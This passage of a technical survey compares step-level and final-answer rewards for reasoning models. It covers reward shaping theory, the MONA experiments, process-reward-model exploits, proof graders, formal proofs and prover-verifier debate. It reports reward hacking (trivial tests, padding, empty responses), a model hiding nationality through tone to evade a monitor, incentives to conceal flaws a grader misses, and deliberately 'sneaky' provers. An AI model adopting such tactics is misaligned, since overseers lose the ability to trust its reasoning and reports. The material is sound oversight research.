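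Final-answer rewards are therefore nearly as informative as step rewards when the learner's attempts cover the steps that matter, but they can be far less informative when the learner has to generalize from a pattern in the rewards. A language model probably falls between these two cases. The number of possible next lines is enormous, but pretraining has already concentrated most of the probability on a small share of them.

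### When one wrong step ruins the answer

So far the final reward has been a sum, but the correctness of a mathematical answer is often closer to a product, because every step has to be right. Emadi gives the example of a chain of 100 steps, each right 99% of the time. On average, 99 steps are right, but the whole chain is right only 37% of the time.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analyze both cases for recorded data. When the total is a sum of H step rewards, each worth up to 1, they prove that about H⁴/ε² solutions are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. The lower bound with step rewards is H³/ε², so seeing only the total adds a factor of H, or 30 times as much data for 30 steps. The worst case depends on noise in the totals. It has one state and two actions at each step, so with exact totals a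 learner could solve for the difference between the actions at every step after little more than H well-chosen attempts.

Learning from final rewards is much harder when the final reward is the product of the step rewards. Ren and Xie's example resembles a combination lock with two choices at each of H steps, where the final reward is 1 only if every choice is right. Random attempts almost always earn 0, which gives hardly any information about which choice was wrong. For a lock with 20 steps, their bound implies that a learner needs more than 260,000 recorded attempts to get within 1/8 of the best reward. With step rewards, one attempt would reveal the whole combination. Poor coverage doesn't explain the difficulty, since C is at most 2.

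Real problems are usually less demanding, because models can correct earlier mistakes and a pretrained model doesn't choose its steps at random. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that easier problems also help when training models to write out steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, gives a more moderate estimate of the advantage of step labels, based on how many labeled examples it takes to train a verifier. If the steps aren't redundant, the advantage grows roughly as n/ln n for chains of n steps. That predicts a factor of 6.7 for 20 steps, and the measured factor on a set of competition mathematics problems was 4.8.

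### Making step rewards out of final rewards

A developer without step labels can estimate them by having a solver finish a partial solution many times and counting how often it gets the right answer. Let μ be the solver's policy. The Q-value of a step, Q(s, a), is the average reward after taking action a in state s and then following μ. The value of a state, V(s), is the average reward when μ chooses that action too. The *advantage* is the difference:

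A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A step's advantage measures how much the step raises the reward the solver can expect. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step by its advantage leads to the same best policy as the original reward, whatever solver the developer uses. This is because the advantages of a policy's steps add up, on average, to the policy's reward minus the solver's, and the solver's reward is the same whichever policy the developer is evaluating.

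Q-values don't have this property. Jia and colleagues give a counterexample, restated here as a choice of method. A model first picks method B or C, then finishes carefully or carelessly. The solver used to estimate the Q-values picks B and always finishes carelessly.

| Solution | Chance of a right answer | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
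| B, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

The best solution is B with a careful finish, which is always right. Q-values give the highest total to C with a careful finish, which is right only two thirds of the time, because they count C's prospects twice, once when the method is chosen and again at the next step. Advantages count only how much each step improves the chance of success, so in this example they add up to the true chance of success.

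Q-values also reward padding. If the solver would succeed 90% of the time from some point, each added line that leaves that chance unchanged earns another 0.9, whereas it would earn 0 if the reward were the advantage.

### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The advantage result is closely related to an older theorem about *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards during training to guide a learner. Suppose a developer gives every state a potential Φ(s), which can be any number that expresses how promising the state looks. For a move from s to s′, the developer adds

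F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove that this addition never changes which policies are optimal.

The proof is short when γ is 1. Let s_(H+1) be the finished solution. The additions over all H steps are

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s_(H+1)) − Φ(s_H)] = Φ(s_(H+1)) − Φ(s₁)

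When the shaping terms are summed over a solution, every potential between the first and last cancels. If all finished solutions have a potential of 0, every solution to the problem loses the same amount, Φ(s₁), so their ranking stays the same. With discounting, the sum is γ^H · Φ(s_(H+1)) − Φ(s₁), and the ranking is again unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that when the starting problem varies, every policy's average reward falls by the average starting potential.

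In written reasoning, the next state is the old text plus the new line, so if the potential Φ is the solver's value V, the original reward plus the shaping reward F is exactly the advantage.

Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that any reward for moves between states that isn't potential-based, apart from rescaling the original reward, can change the best policy in some problems. Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. A potential-based reward would have subtracted whatever the cyclist gained by approaching the goal when it rode away again. A fixed bonus for every correct-looking line of reasoning has the same flaw, so it rewards padding.

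The theorem covers only rewards added to the original one. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a learned reward that replaces the original has no such guarantee. Training only on a process reward model's scores may therefore change which policy is best, possibly to one that writes impressive steps but gets more answers wrong.

### What a step reward has to add

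Suppose a model can solve the pencil problem silently, and a correct answer earns 1. A weaker solver would succeed 50% of the time from the bare problem, 70% after the first line and 90% after the second. With these chances as potentials, the rewards are:

| Strategy | First line | Second line | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the steps | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Print only "6" | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

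A model that invents the same two lines after finding the answer also gets 0.50, so the two strategies still tie, as they did before the developer added step rewards. Step rewards that only redistribute the final reward can't make disclosure optimal if it wasn't already.

Shaping rewards can still affect which strategy a model learns. Bahrpeyma describes a proof by Wiewiora that, for a simple learner that keeps a table of estimates, shaping has the same effect as starting with higher estimates for promising states. If a model needs written steps to reach the answer, this head start could help it discover them sooner. If it doesn't need them, shaping might influence which of several equally rewarded strategies it learns.

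Final-answer rewards alone can sometimes favor informative text. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a verifier that writes out its thoughts before predicting whether a solution succeeds. The thoughts must contain information about which steps are correct if the prediction is hard to make from the solution alone, the verifier is usually right, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. This guarantee is weak, because when the outcome is only right or wrong, it covers at most one bit of information, which a verdict of "wrong" alone already provides by revealing that some step failed.

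Showing the work is strictly better only if the step reward adds something that an answer without steps can't earn. One way to do this is to deliberately break a condition of the shaping theorem. Bahrpeyma notes that, for the theorem to hold, the final potential must not depend on the model's last action. If the developer gives finished solutions a potential of 0.1 when they include valid steps and 0 when they don't, showing the steps earns 0.60 and printing only "6" earns 0.50. The model gets this bonus once per solution, so the bonus doesn't encourage padding.

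In all of these theorems, the action is the written text, so any potential or step bonus gives an invented derivation the same reward as an identical real one.

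## Experiments comparing step rewards with final-answer rewards

The theorems in the previous section assume accurate step rewards, but in practice the person or model judging each step is sometimes wrong. Early interest in step rewards came largely from an argument about safety. In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organization Ought argued that developers should train AI systems on how they reach their results rather than on how well those results score.

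They start with how people come to trust things they can't test in advance. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. An AI system could earn trust the same way when answering a question about iron supplements. It would search for studies, discard the unsuitable ones and combine the rest, while people supervised each stage.

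Stuhlmüller and Byun saw two advantages in process supervision. It doesn't depend on results, which for long-range forecasts and policy decisions come too late to train on or never come. Even when results are available, any measurement of them only approximates what people want, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. But they doubted that process supervision would become the dominant approach, because tuning every part of a system toward one overall metric almost always improves that metric, although the parts then lose their separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing had both already moved to this kind of tuning.

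However, as earlier sections showed, rewarding judged steps trains a model to write steps the judge likes. When the judge can't check an explanation, this training can push the model toward persuasion. Uesato and colleagues also caution that most of the reasoning may happen in the network's internal activations, whatever the written steps contain.

### Approval without credit for later results

One variant allows for the judge's mistakes and limits what a model can gain from them over several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). A step here is an action that brings a reward or an outside response, such as submitting code, so one step may contain many lines of reasoning.

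Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it with only

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer looks ahead, but the model earns nothing for what actually happens next. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards. The incentive to influence the approval itself remains, for example by making a human rater think that a bad action will turn out well.

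In the main MONA experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote the code. A model judge rewarded the test cases for being valid and correct, but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. The code's reward depended on the share of these tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all expected the same output, and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its training reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced better code despite a lower training reward.

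Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted toward the choice of tests. Without that link, easy and thorough tests can earn the same reward, which removes the model's reason to prefer the easy ones. The researchers had to prompt the model to be a "bad programmer" so that it had something left to learn, which makes the size of the effect hard to generalize.

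In a second test, on hidden reasoning, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalized mentions of nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions, because the model was not rewarded for writing a version that made the later decision easier.

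MONA fails if the approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewrite by whether a frozen model then made the right decision, the hidden signals returned. MONA therefore can't use the automatic method of getting step rewards described in the previous section, in which a solver finishes each partial solution many times.

MONA also can't teach a model a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize as good, and Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced one of their tests, which used a small simulated world where an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice, and then replaced the ideal approval signal with a learned one. The agent did worse because it learned too little, not because it went back to blocking the camera.

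### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on written reasoning. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. They measured *final-answer error*, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and *trace error*, the share of right answers that come with at least one wrong step. Human raters estimated trace error from 200 solutions per method.

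One version of the model learned to imitate human-written solutions. The researchers count this as process supervision because the model learns from every line. Another version saw only five worked examples and then learned from whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer.

The experiments also used two reward models to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. Both scored the solution after every step. The process reward model learned from human judgments of 9,856 steps, while the outcome reward model learned to predict whether the solution would end in the right answer.

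| Training | Selection method | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rewards | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer rewards | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Final-answer rewards led to almost as many right answers as step rewards, with one to four tokens of labeling per problem instead of hundreds. But the reasoning that led to those answers contained more bad steps. In one example, the model correctly worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the number to get the right total for two days.

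The trace error rates are rough estimates. The 19.8% rate falls to 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters marked it, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. Under the same two rules, the 11.4% rate ranges from 4.8% to 18.0%.

The two versions also differed in more than their supervision, since only one had been trained on thousands of human solutions. Adding answer rewards to that model is a better test of how they affect the way a model already reasons. This lowered its final-answer error from 22.3% to 20.2% and left its trace error about the same, at 12.1%. That is roughly the expected result when sound and flawed reasoning earn the same reward for reaching the same answer.

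Only one method in the study used step scores for reinforcement learning. At each step, the model proposed 96 candidates and kept the one that the process reward model scored highest, until it had a full solution to imitate. This gave a final-answer error of 12.9% and a trace error of 3.8%. Selecting whole solutions with the outcome reward model did just as well, with errors of 12.7% and 3.4%.

The outcome reward model had apparently learned to judge steps without being trained on step labels. Its scores matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Spotting a bad step is probably easier for it than working out the answer. In mathematics, wrong steps seldom lead to right answers, and Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in other fields. If manipulating users raises their satisfaction ratings, training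 a reward model on those ratings would not teach it to score manipulation lower.

### Competition problems and lucky answers

Step labels had a clear advantage in a larger experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from OpenAI's GPT-4. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, mostly stopping at the first mistake. For most of the project, the researchers showed labelers solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because each had to contain a mistake the model had missed. The researchers released the labels as PRM800K.

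Another model generated many solutions to each test problem, and each reward model selected the solution it scored highest. The process reward model scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct. The solutions it selected had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, its selections were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

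The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of the data. A less obvious confound is that some of the outcome reward model's training labels were misleading, because final-answer checks accept right answers reached by wrong steps.

To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of labels. The large process reward model stood in for the human labelers. Applied to two faulty solutions of the pencil problem, the three kinds of labels would be:

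| Kind of label | 4 × 12 = 46, 46 − 6 = 42, 42 ÷ 7 = 6 | 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 6 = 42, 42 ÷ 7 = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each step, from the large model | Wrong from step 1 | Wrong at step 3 |
| Whole solution, from the large model | Wrong | Wrong |
| Final-answer check | Right | Wrong |

Step labels produced the best reward models at every amount of data, and final-answer checks the worst. Part of the original advantage therefore came from rejecting lucky answers, and the rest from showing where each mistake was. Lightman and colleagues consider the middle row the fairer form of outcome supervision because lucky answers may be unusually common on MATH.

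They attribute the difference from the grade-school results mainly to scale. In their data, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels pulled ahead when both were plentiful. (They also describe the earlier study as finding that process supervision needed less data, but Uesato and colleagues found the reverse.)

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the results, describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". It also reports a "negative alignment tax", meaning the safer method also performed better. But Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to select among finished solutions. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions on the step scores, so it could not adapt to the reward model's mistakes.

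That difference matters for incentives. If the reward model overrates a kind of bad step that appears in one solution in 1,000, a selector that sees 100 solutions will encounter it on about a tenth of problems. Reinforcement learning will make the step more common each time it earns a high score, until it may appear in nearly every solution.

### Training on the step scores

The first widely copied recipe for reasoning models did not use step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

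DeepSeek tried process reward models and gives three reasons for setting them aside. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a policy in training will find ways to exploit a learned reward model, so the developer has to keep retraining it. *DeepSeek-R1* still describes such models as good at ranking finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues used them.

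Training R1-Zero with answer rewards produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. It encourages legibility but does not check whether the reasoning is faithful.

#### How the scores add up

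Part of the difficulty with step scores lies in how to combine them. The following table gives the total for solutions of different lengths if a process reward model gives every step 0.95:

| Rule | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 0.95 | 2.85 | 9.50 |
| Multiply the scores | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Take the lowest score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Adding up the scores of a solution's steps rewards padding, and multiplying them rewards leaving steps out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests rewarding each step with the logarithm of its probability of being correct, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. Using the lowest step score as the reward can also favor shorter solutions, because ending a solution one step earlier never lowers that score and may raise it if the omitted step is risky.

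In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared training under two rules for crediting reasoning steps. Under the usual rule, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, the first gets 1.8, and even the bad third step gets 0.1. Their alternative gives the lowest score, here −0.6, to every step up to and including the one that received it, and gives later steps zero.

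Summing the step scores made training collapse almost from the start. The reward model gave high scores to opening remarks about how to approach a problem, so the policy learned to write those instead of solving the problem. With the alternative rule, the policy did about as well as one trained on answer checks, with 30% as many training steps. The best version of one model was trained on step scores combined with a small share of answer-based rewards (10%). Even so, the paper also reports exploits in which the policy wrote solutions with one step or none.

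#### What policies learn to exploit

The labels used to train a process reward model influence which exploit a policy finds. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with one reward model eventually gave empty or nonsensical responses that still scored highly. A policy trained with a second reward model, which had learned without human step labels, wrote a single step and then stopped. The researchers then used the second reward model to relabel the solutions in PRM800K and trained a third on the new labels. With this third model, the policy stopped giving trivial responses but began to put its whole solution into one long step. The solution still showed its reasoning, but the reward model could no longer judge the steps separately.

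Process reward models can also ignore irrelevant changes in wording but still miss errors. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that rephrasing a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1. But when the researchers paired solutions with unrelated questions, a reward model from the Qwen family mostly kept its high scores. Another model, Skywork, gave the mismatched solutions much lower scores, but was less reliable when the researchers inserted false assumptions into the reasoning.

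Tiwari and colleagues then trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME problems, using only step scores as the reward. Its reward rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%, and they attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style. When trained against Skywork, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. When trained against the Qwen reward model, with each solution scored by its lowest-rated step, it avoided mistakes by writing very little of substance. AIME is too hard for most models of this size, so the low accuracy partly reflects the policy's limits. The experiment still shows that a policy can earn a nearly perfect process score while getting almost no answers right.

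*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also judges step rewards easier to exploit than rewards based on checked answers, and much more expensive to label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a similar trade-off for 2026 and describes combinations of the two as hard to balance. Cheng and colleagues' results favor a combination, but cover only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters. All of these experiments measured whether steps or answers were correct, and none tested whether step rewards make reasoning faithful.

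### When the work is the answer

A proof problem asks for the steps themselves, so a model can't earn full reward by printing only the conclusion, as it can when only the final answer is graded. A developer still needs someone or something to grade the proof.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to do this for proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Experts first scored a sample of proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap got 0. The grader, which they call a verifier, read a proof, listed its problems and gave its own score s′. If the expert's score was s, the grader earned

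1 − |s′ − s|

Rewarding a grader only for accurate scores has the same weakness as rewarding final answers. The grader could correctly give a flawed proof 0, invent the flaw, and still earn full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the problems the grader listed were real and justified its score. They multiplied the grader's accuracy by the second model's rating to set its reward, so a correct score with an entirely invented justification earned nothing. The average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The second model supplied those ratings, so they may overstate the improvement.

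#### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

The model that writes proofs learned from the grader's scores. At first, when Shao and colleagues asked it to assess its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. They therefore required it to follow each proof with an analysis and a score for itself, and rewarded both parts. If both are in the required format, the reward is

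0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the model's score for itself, and m is the second model's rating of the self-analysis. If m is 1, the rewards are:

| Grader's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a flaw that the grader will find always earns more reward than denying it, and fixing the flaw earns even more. Leaving out details lowers the reward by 0.38 even if the model admits the omission, so a model that can produce the full argument does strictly best by showing it.

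The formula also avoids the loophole from the earlier section on scoring rules, where a model could gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Suppose a proof attempt has a chance p, below one half, of scoring 1, and otherwise scores 0. The model's best self-score is then 0, and its average reward is 0.24 + 0.52p. This average rises with p because the proof has more weight than the self-assessment, so an attempt with some chance of success earns more on average than a worthless one honestly labeled.

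The accuracy term is not a proper scoring rule. If a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, claiming a score of 1 makes the term 0.6 on average, while claiming 0.5 makes it 0.5. The model therefore does best by claiming the proof is perfect and leaving out any uncertainty.

A more serious limit is that the formula measures honesty against the grader's opinion. Suppose the grader misses a gap in a proof and gives it a score of 1. A model that reports the gap and scores itself 0.5 gets a reward of at most 0.88, while one that doesn't report it can get 1. The model therefore has an incentive to disclose only the flaws that the grader is likely to find.

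For this reason the grader has to keep up as the proofs improve. Shao and colleagues ran it many times on each new proof, used the second model to confirm the problems it reported, and trained it further on the results. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a real problem. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and spot checks agreed well with experts. It amounts to paying the retraining cost that had put DeepSeek off learned reward models for R1. (Other researchers train a checker against a solver that deliberately tries to deceive it.)

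With a great deal of computation per problem, the finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grader. When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof.

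It is less clear how much of that candor came from the reward, because the prompt also told the model that the worst response was a wrong solution presented as correct. The published experiments compare the finished model with other companies' models, not with a version that had the same prompt but no reward for self-assessment.

### Proofs that a program checks

A developer can avoid a learned grader by requiring proofs in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, a program checks that every inference follows from the rules of logic. Shao and colleagues note that a proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct, and that persuasive writing makes no difference. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the 2024 Olympiad with formal proofs, and Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems in 2025.

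If the reward is 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and 0 otherwise, a proof missing a step that Lean can't fill in earns nothing, so writing a complete argument is the only strategy that earns a reward. The grader in *DeepSeekMath-V2* would give the same proof 0.5 if the gap were minor. Lean can fill in some routine steps automatically, so a model may leave those out. Lean also has a placeholder for unfinished parts, which the reward program has to reject.

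Such a strict reward is harder to learn from because a long proof with one missing step gets the same reward as no attempt, much as in Ren and Xie's combination-lock problem. The formal statement must also match the intended question, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A proof that a program can check in seconds may still be very hard for a person to follow.

A formal proof shows a valid argument, but not how the model found it. A model asked for the sum of the first n odd numbers might try a few cases, get 1, 4, 9 and 16, and guess n². It can then prove the guess by noting that n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², so adding the next odd number to a square gives the next square. The proof doesn't show that the model guessed the formula from a few cases. It would be identical, and earn the same reward, if the model had remembered it from a textbook or copied it from a leaked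 solution.

This matters to an overseer who wants to know whether the model cheated, or whether it could solve a similar problem without help, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Systems that write formal proofs often reason in ordinary language first, and an overseer would look at that reasoning. But if the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, the proof is the final result, and the reasoning before it is again under outcome supervision.

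## Training a solver to convince a weaker checker

A program like Lean can check only arguments written in a formal language, and most reasoning isn't. A person or a model has to check the rest. This checker is often less capable than the solver, and a persuasive mistake may fool it. Some researchers therefore reward a solver for convincing a weak checker, and train the checker on the work of another solver that tries to deceive it. The idea comes from a part of computer science that studies how a weak party can rely on a stronger one without trusting it.

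### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited time that a claim is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. A good proof system is *complete*, meaning the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and *sound*, meaning the verifier very probably rejects a false claim, whatever the prover does.

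Suppose a prover multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and claims the result is C. Repeating the work in the usual way takes a billion multiplications, while a test by Freivalds takes about three million. The verifier picks a random list r of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by that product, and compares the answer with C times r. The two always match if C is right and differ at least half the time if C is wrong anywhere. A wrong C therefore passes ten independent tests less than once in a thousand attempts.

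The verifier learns that C is right but not how the prover found it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call this "verifiability without transparency". They study a human verifier who sometimes makes mistakes. If a single failed check leads to rejection and the person does each check correctly 98% of the time, their theorem guarantees only an 82% chance that a true claim passes ten checks. Adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

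### Paying the prover for the truth

*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) replaces the possibly malicious prover with one who wants the highest payment. The verifier computes the payment quickly, using some randomness, and the prover must earn strictly more on average by giving the true answer than by giving any other. Azar and Micali achieve this with the Brier score, the proper scoring rule described in an earlier section, which rewards honest probabilities.

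Their main example is counting how many settings of some true-or-false variables make a formula true. Take the formula "c is true, and a or b is true". Its three variables have eight possible settings, and three of them work. The prover reports a count y. The verifier tries one random setting, records t = 1 if it works and t = 0 if it doesn't, and pays

2 − 2(t − y/8)²

This is a simpler way of writing Azar and Micali's formula. The payments for four possible reports are:

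| Reported count | If the setting works (chance 3/8) | If it fails (chance 5/8) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

Reporting the true count earns the highest expected reward, even though the verifier tried only one setting and still can't confirm the answer. *Rational proofs for quantum computing* (2018) gives the general rule that a false report lowers the expected reward by the sum of the squared errors in the stated probabilities. Reporting 4 overstates the chance of success by 1/8 and understates the chance of failure by 1/8, so it lowers the expected reward by 2/64, or about 0.03.

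Under standard assumptions, a verifier can solve some problems with a single paid message that it can't solve with a single message in an ordinary proof. But the prover sends only a number, and Azar and Micali point out that the verifier learns nothing about how the prover computed it. A payment can therefore make an honest answer strictly optimal without giving the prover any reason to show its work.

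The incentive can also be extremely weak. With 20 variables instead of three, a count that is off by one lowers the prover's average reward by about two trillionths. If computation carries any penalty, the prover would do better to estimate the count from a sample, and reinforcement learning would have no realistic chance of detecting the difference.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Some arguments are too long for the verifier to read. In recursive debate, one model breaks its argument into smaller claims, an opponent picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim. A dishonest debater can still hide a flaw where neither side can find it.

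Suppose a debater claims that a large number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The opponent knows this but can't tell which one to challenge, because finding it would mean factoring the number.

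*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the opponent an easier job than finding the flaw. The opponent, called the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover picks a claim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks the claim into smaller ones, which the estimator also rates. If the new ratings show an error in the direction the prover predicted, the prover earns a reward proportional to the error and the estimator loses the same amount. A human judges the last claim.

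In the example, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. The prover hasn't identified which range does, so it will probably pick one that doesn't. The estimate for that range is off by only 10 percentage points, so the prover gains little reward by hiding the flaw.

#### What the theorems promise

An honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ. If each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being misjudged, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of changing. If two thirds of studies find a drug effective, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do. If an argument needs all of its ten claims to be true, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of error in each can add up to 10%. Long mathematical proofs are therefore a poor fit, and they suggest leaving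 those to Lean.

For a debate with d levels, the paper proves two results:

- An honest prover who can answer every smaller claim, and whose argument has stability ρ, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- Against any prover, some estimator can limit the average reward to that amount times the prover's share of right answers, plus a small error.

The second result doesn't require a stable argument. The prover may lose with a true argument that is too unstable, but instability doesn't help a false argument win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the prover commits to a strategy before the estimator responds, and nearly always has a stable argument it can defend, then it answers almost every question correctly at any equilibrium. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability.

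Under these guarantees, the reward for honesty can be small and the computation large. With ρ = 4 and three levels, honesty is guaranteed to earn only 1/256 on average, on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. This factor is 64 for two claims but more than a billion for ten. The paper has no experiments, so it is unclear how small the reward or how large the computation would be in practice.

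### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained language models in a simpler game, where the prover writes a single solution and the verifier asks no questions. They used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems with known answers. The same prover model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In both, it should convince the verifier, with a correct solution in the helpful role and an incorrect one in the sneaky role.

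Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 to 1, and let c be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier's loss is

½ · ℓ(v, c) for the helpful solution + ½ · ℓ(v, c) for the sneaky solution

averaged over problems. The function ℓ is zero when v equals c and positive otherwise, so the verifier does best by giving every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0.

The prover's reward has to meet two conditions. Any solution that fits the prover's role must earn more than any solution that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, a higher verifier score must earn more. A simple reward that meets both is v for a solution that fits and −1 for one that doesn't:

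| Solution | Verifier's score | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Right but obscure | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Wrong with a subtle flaw | 0.7 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Wrong with an obvious flaw | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 |

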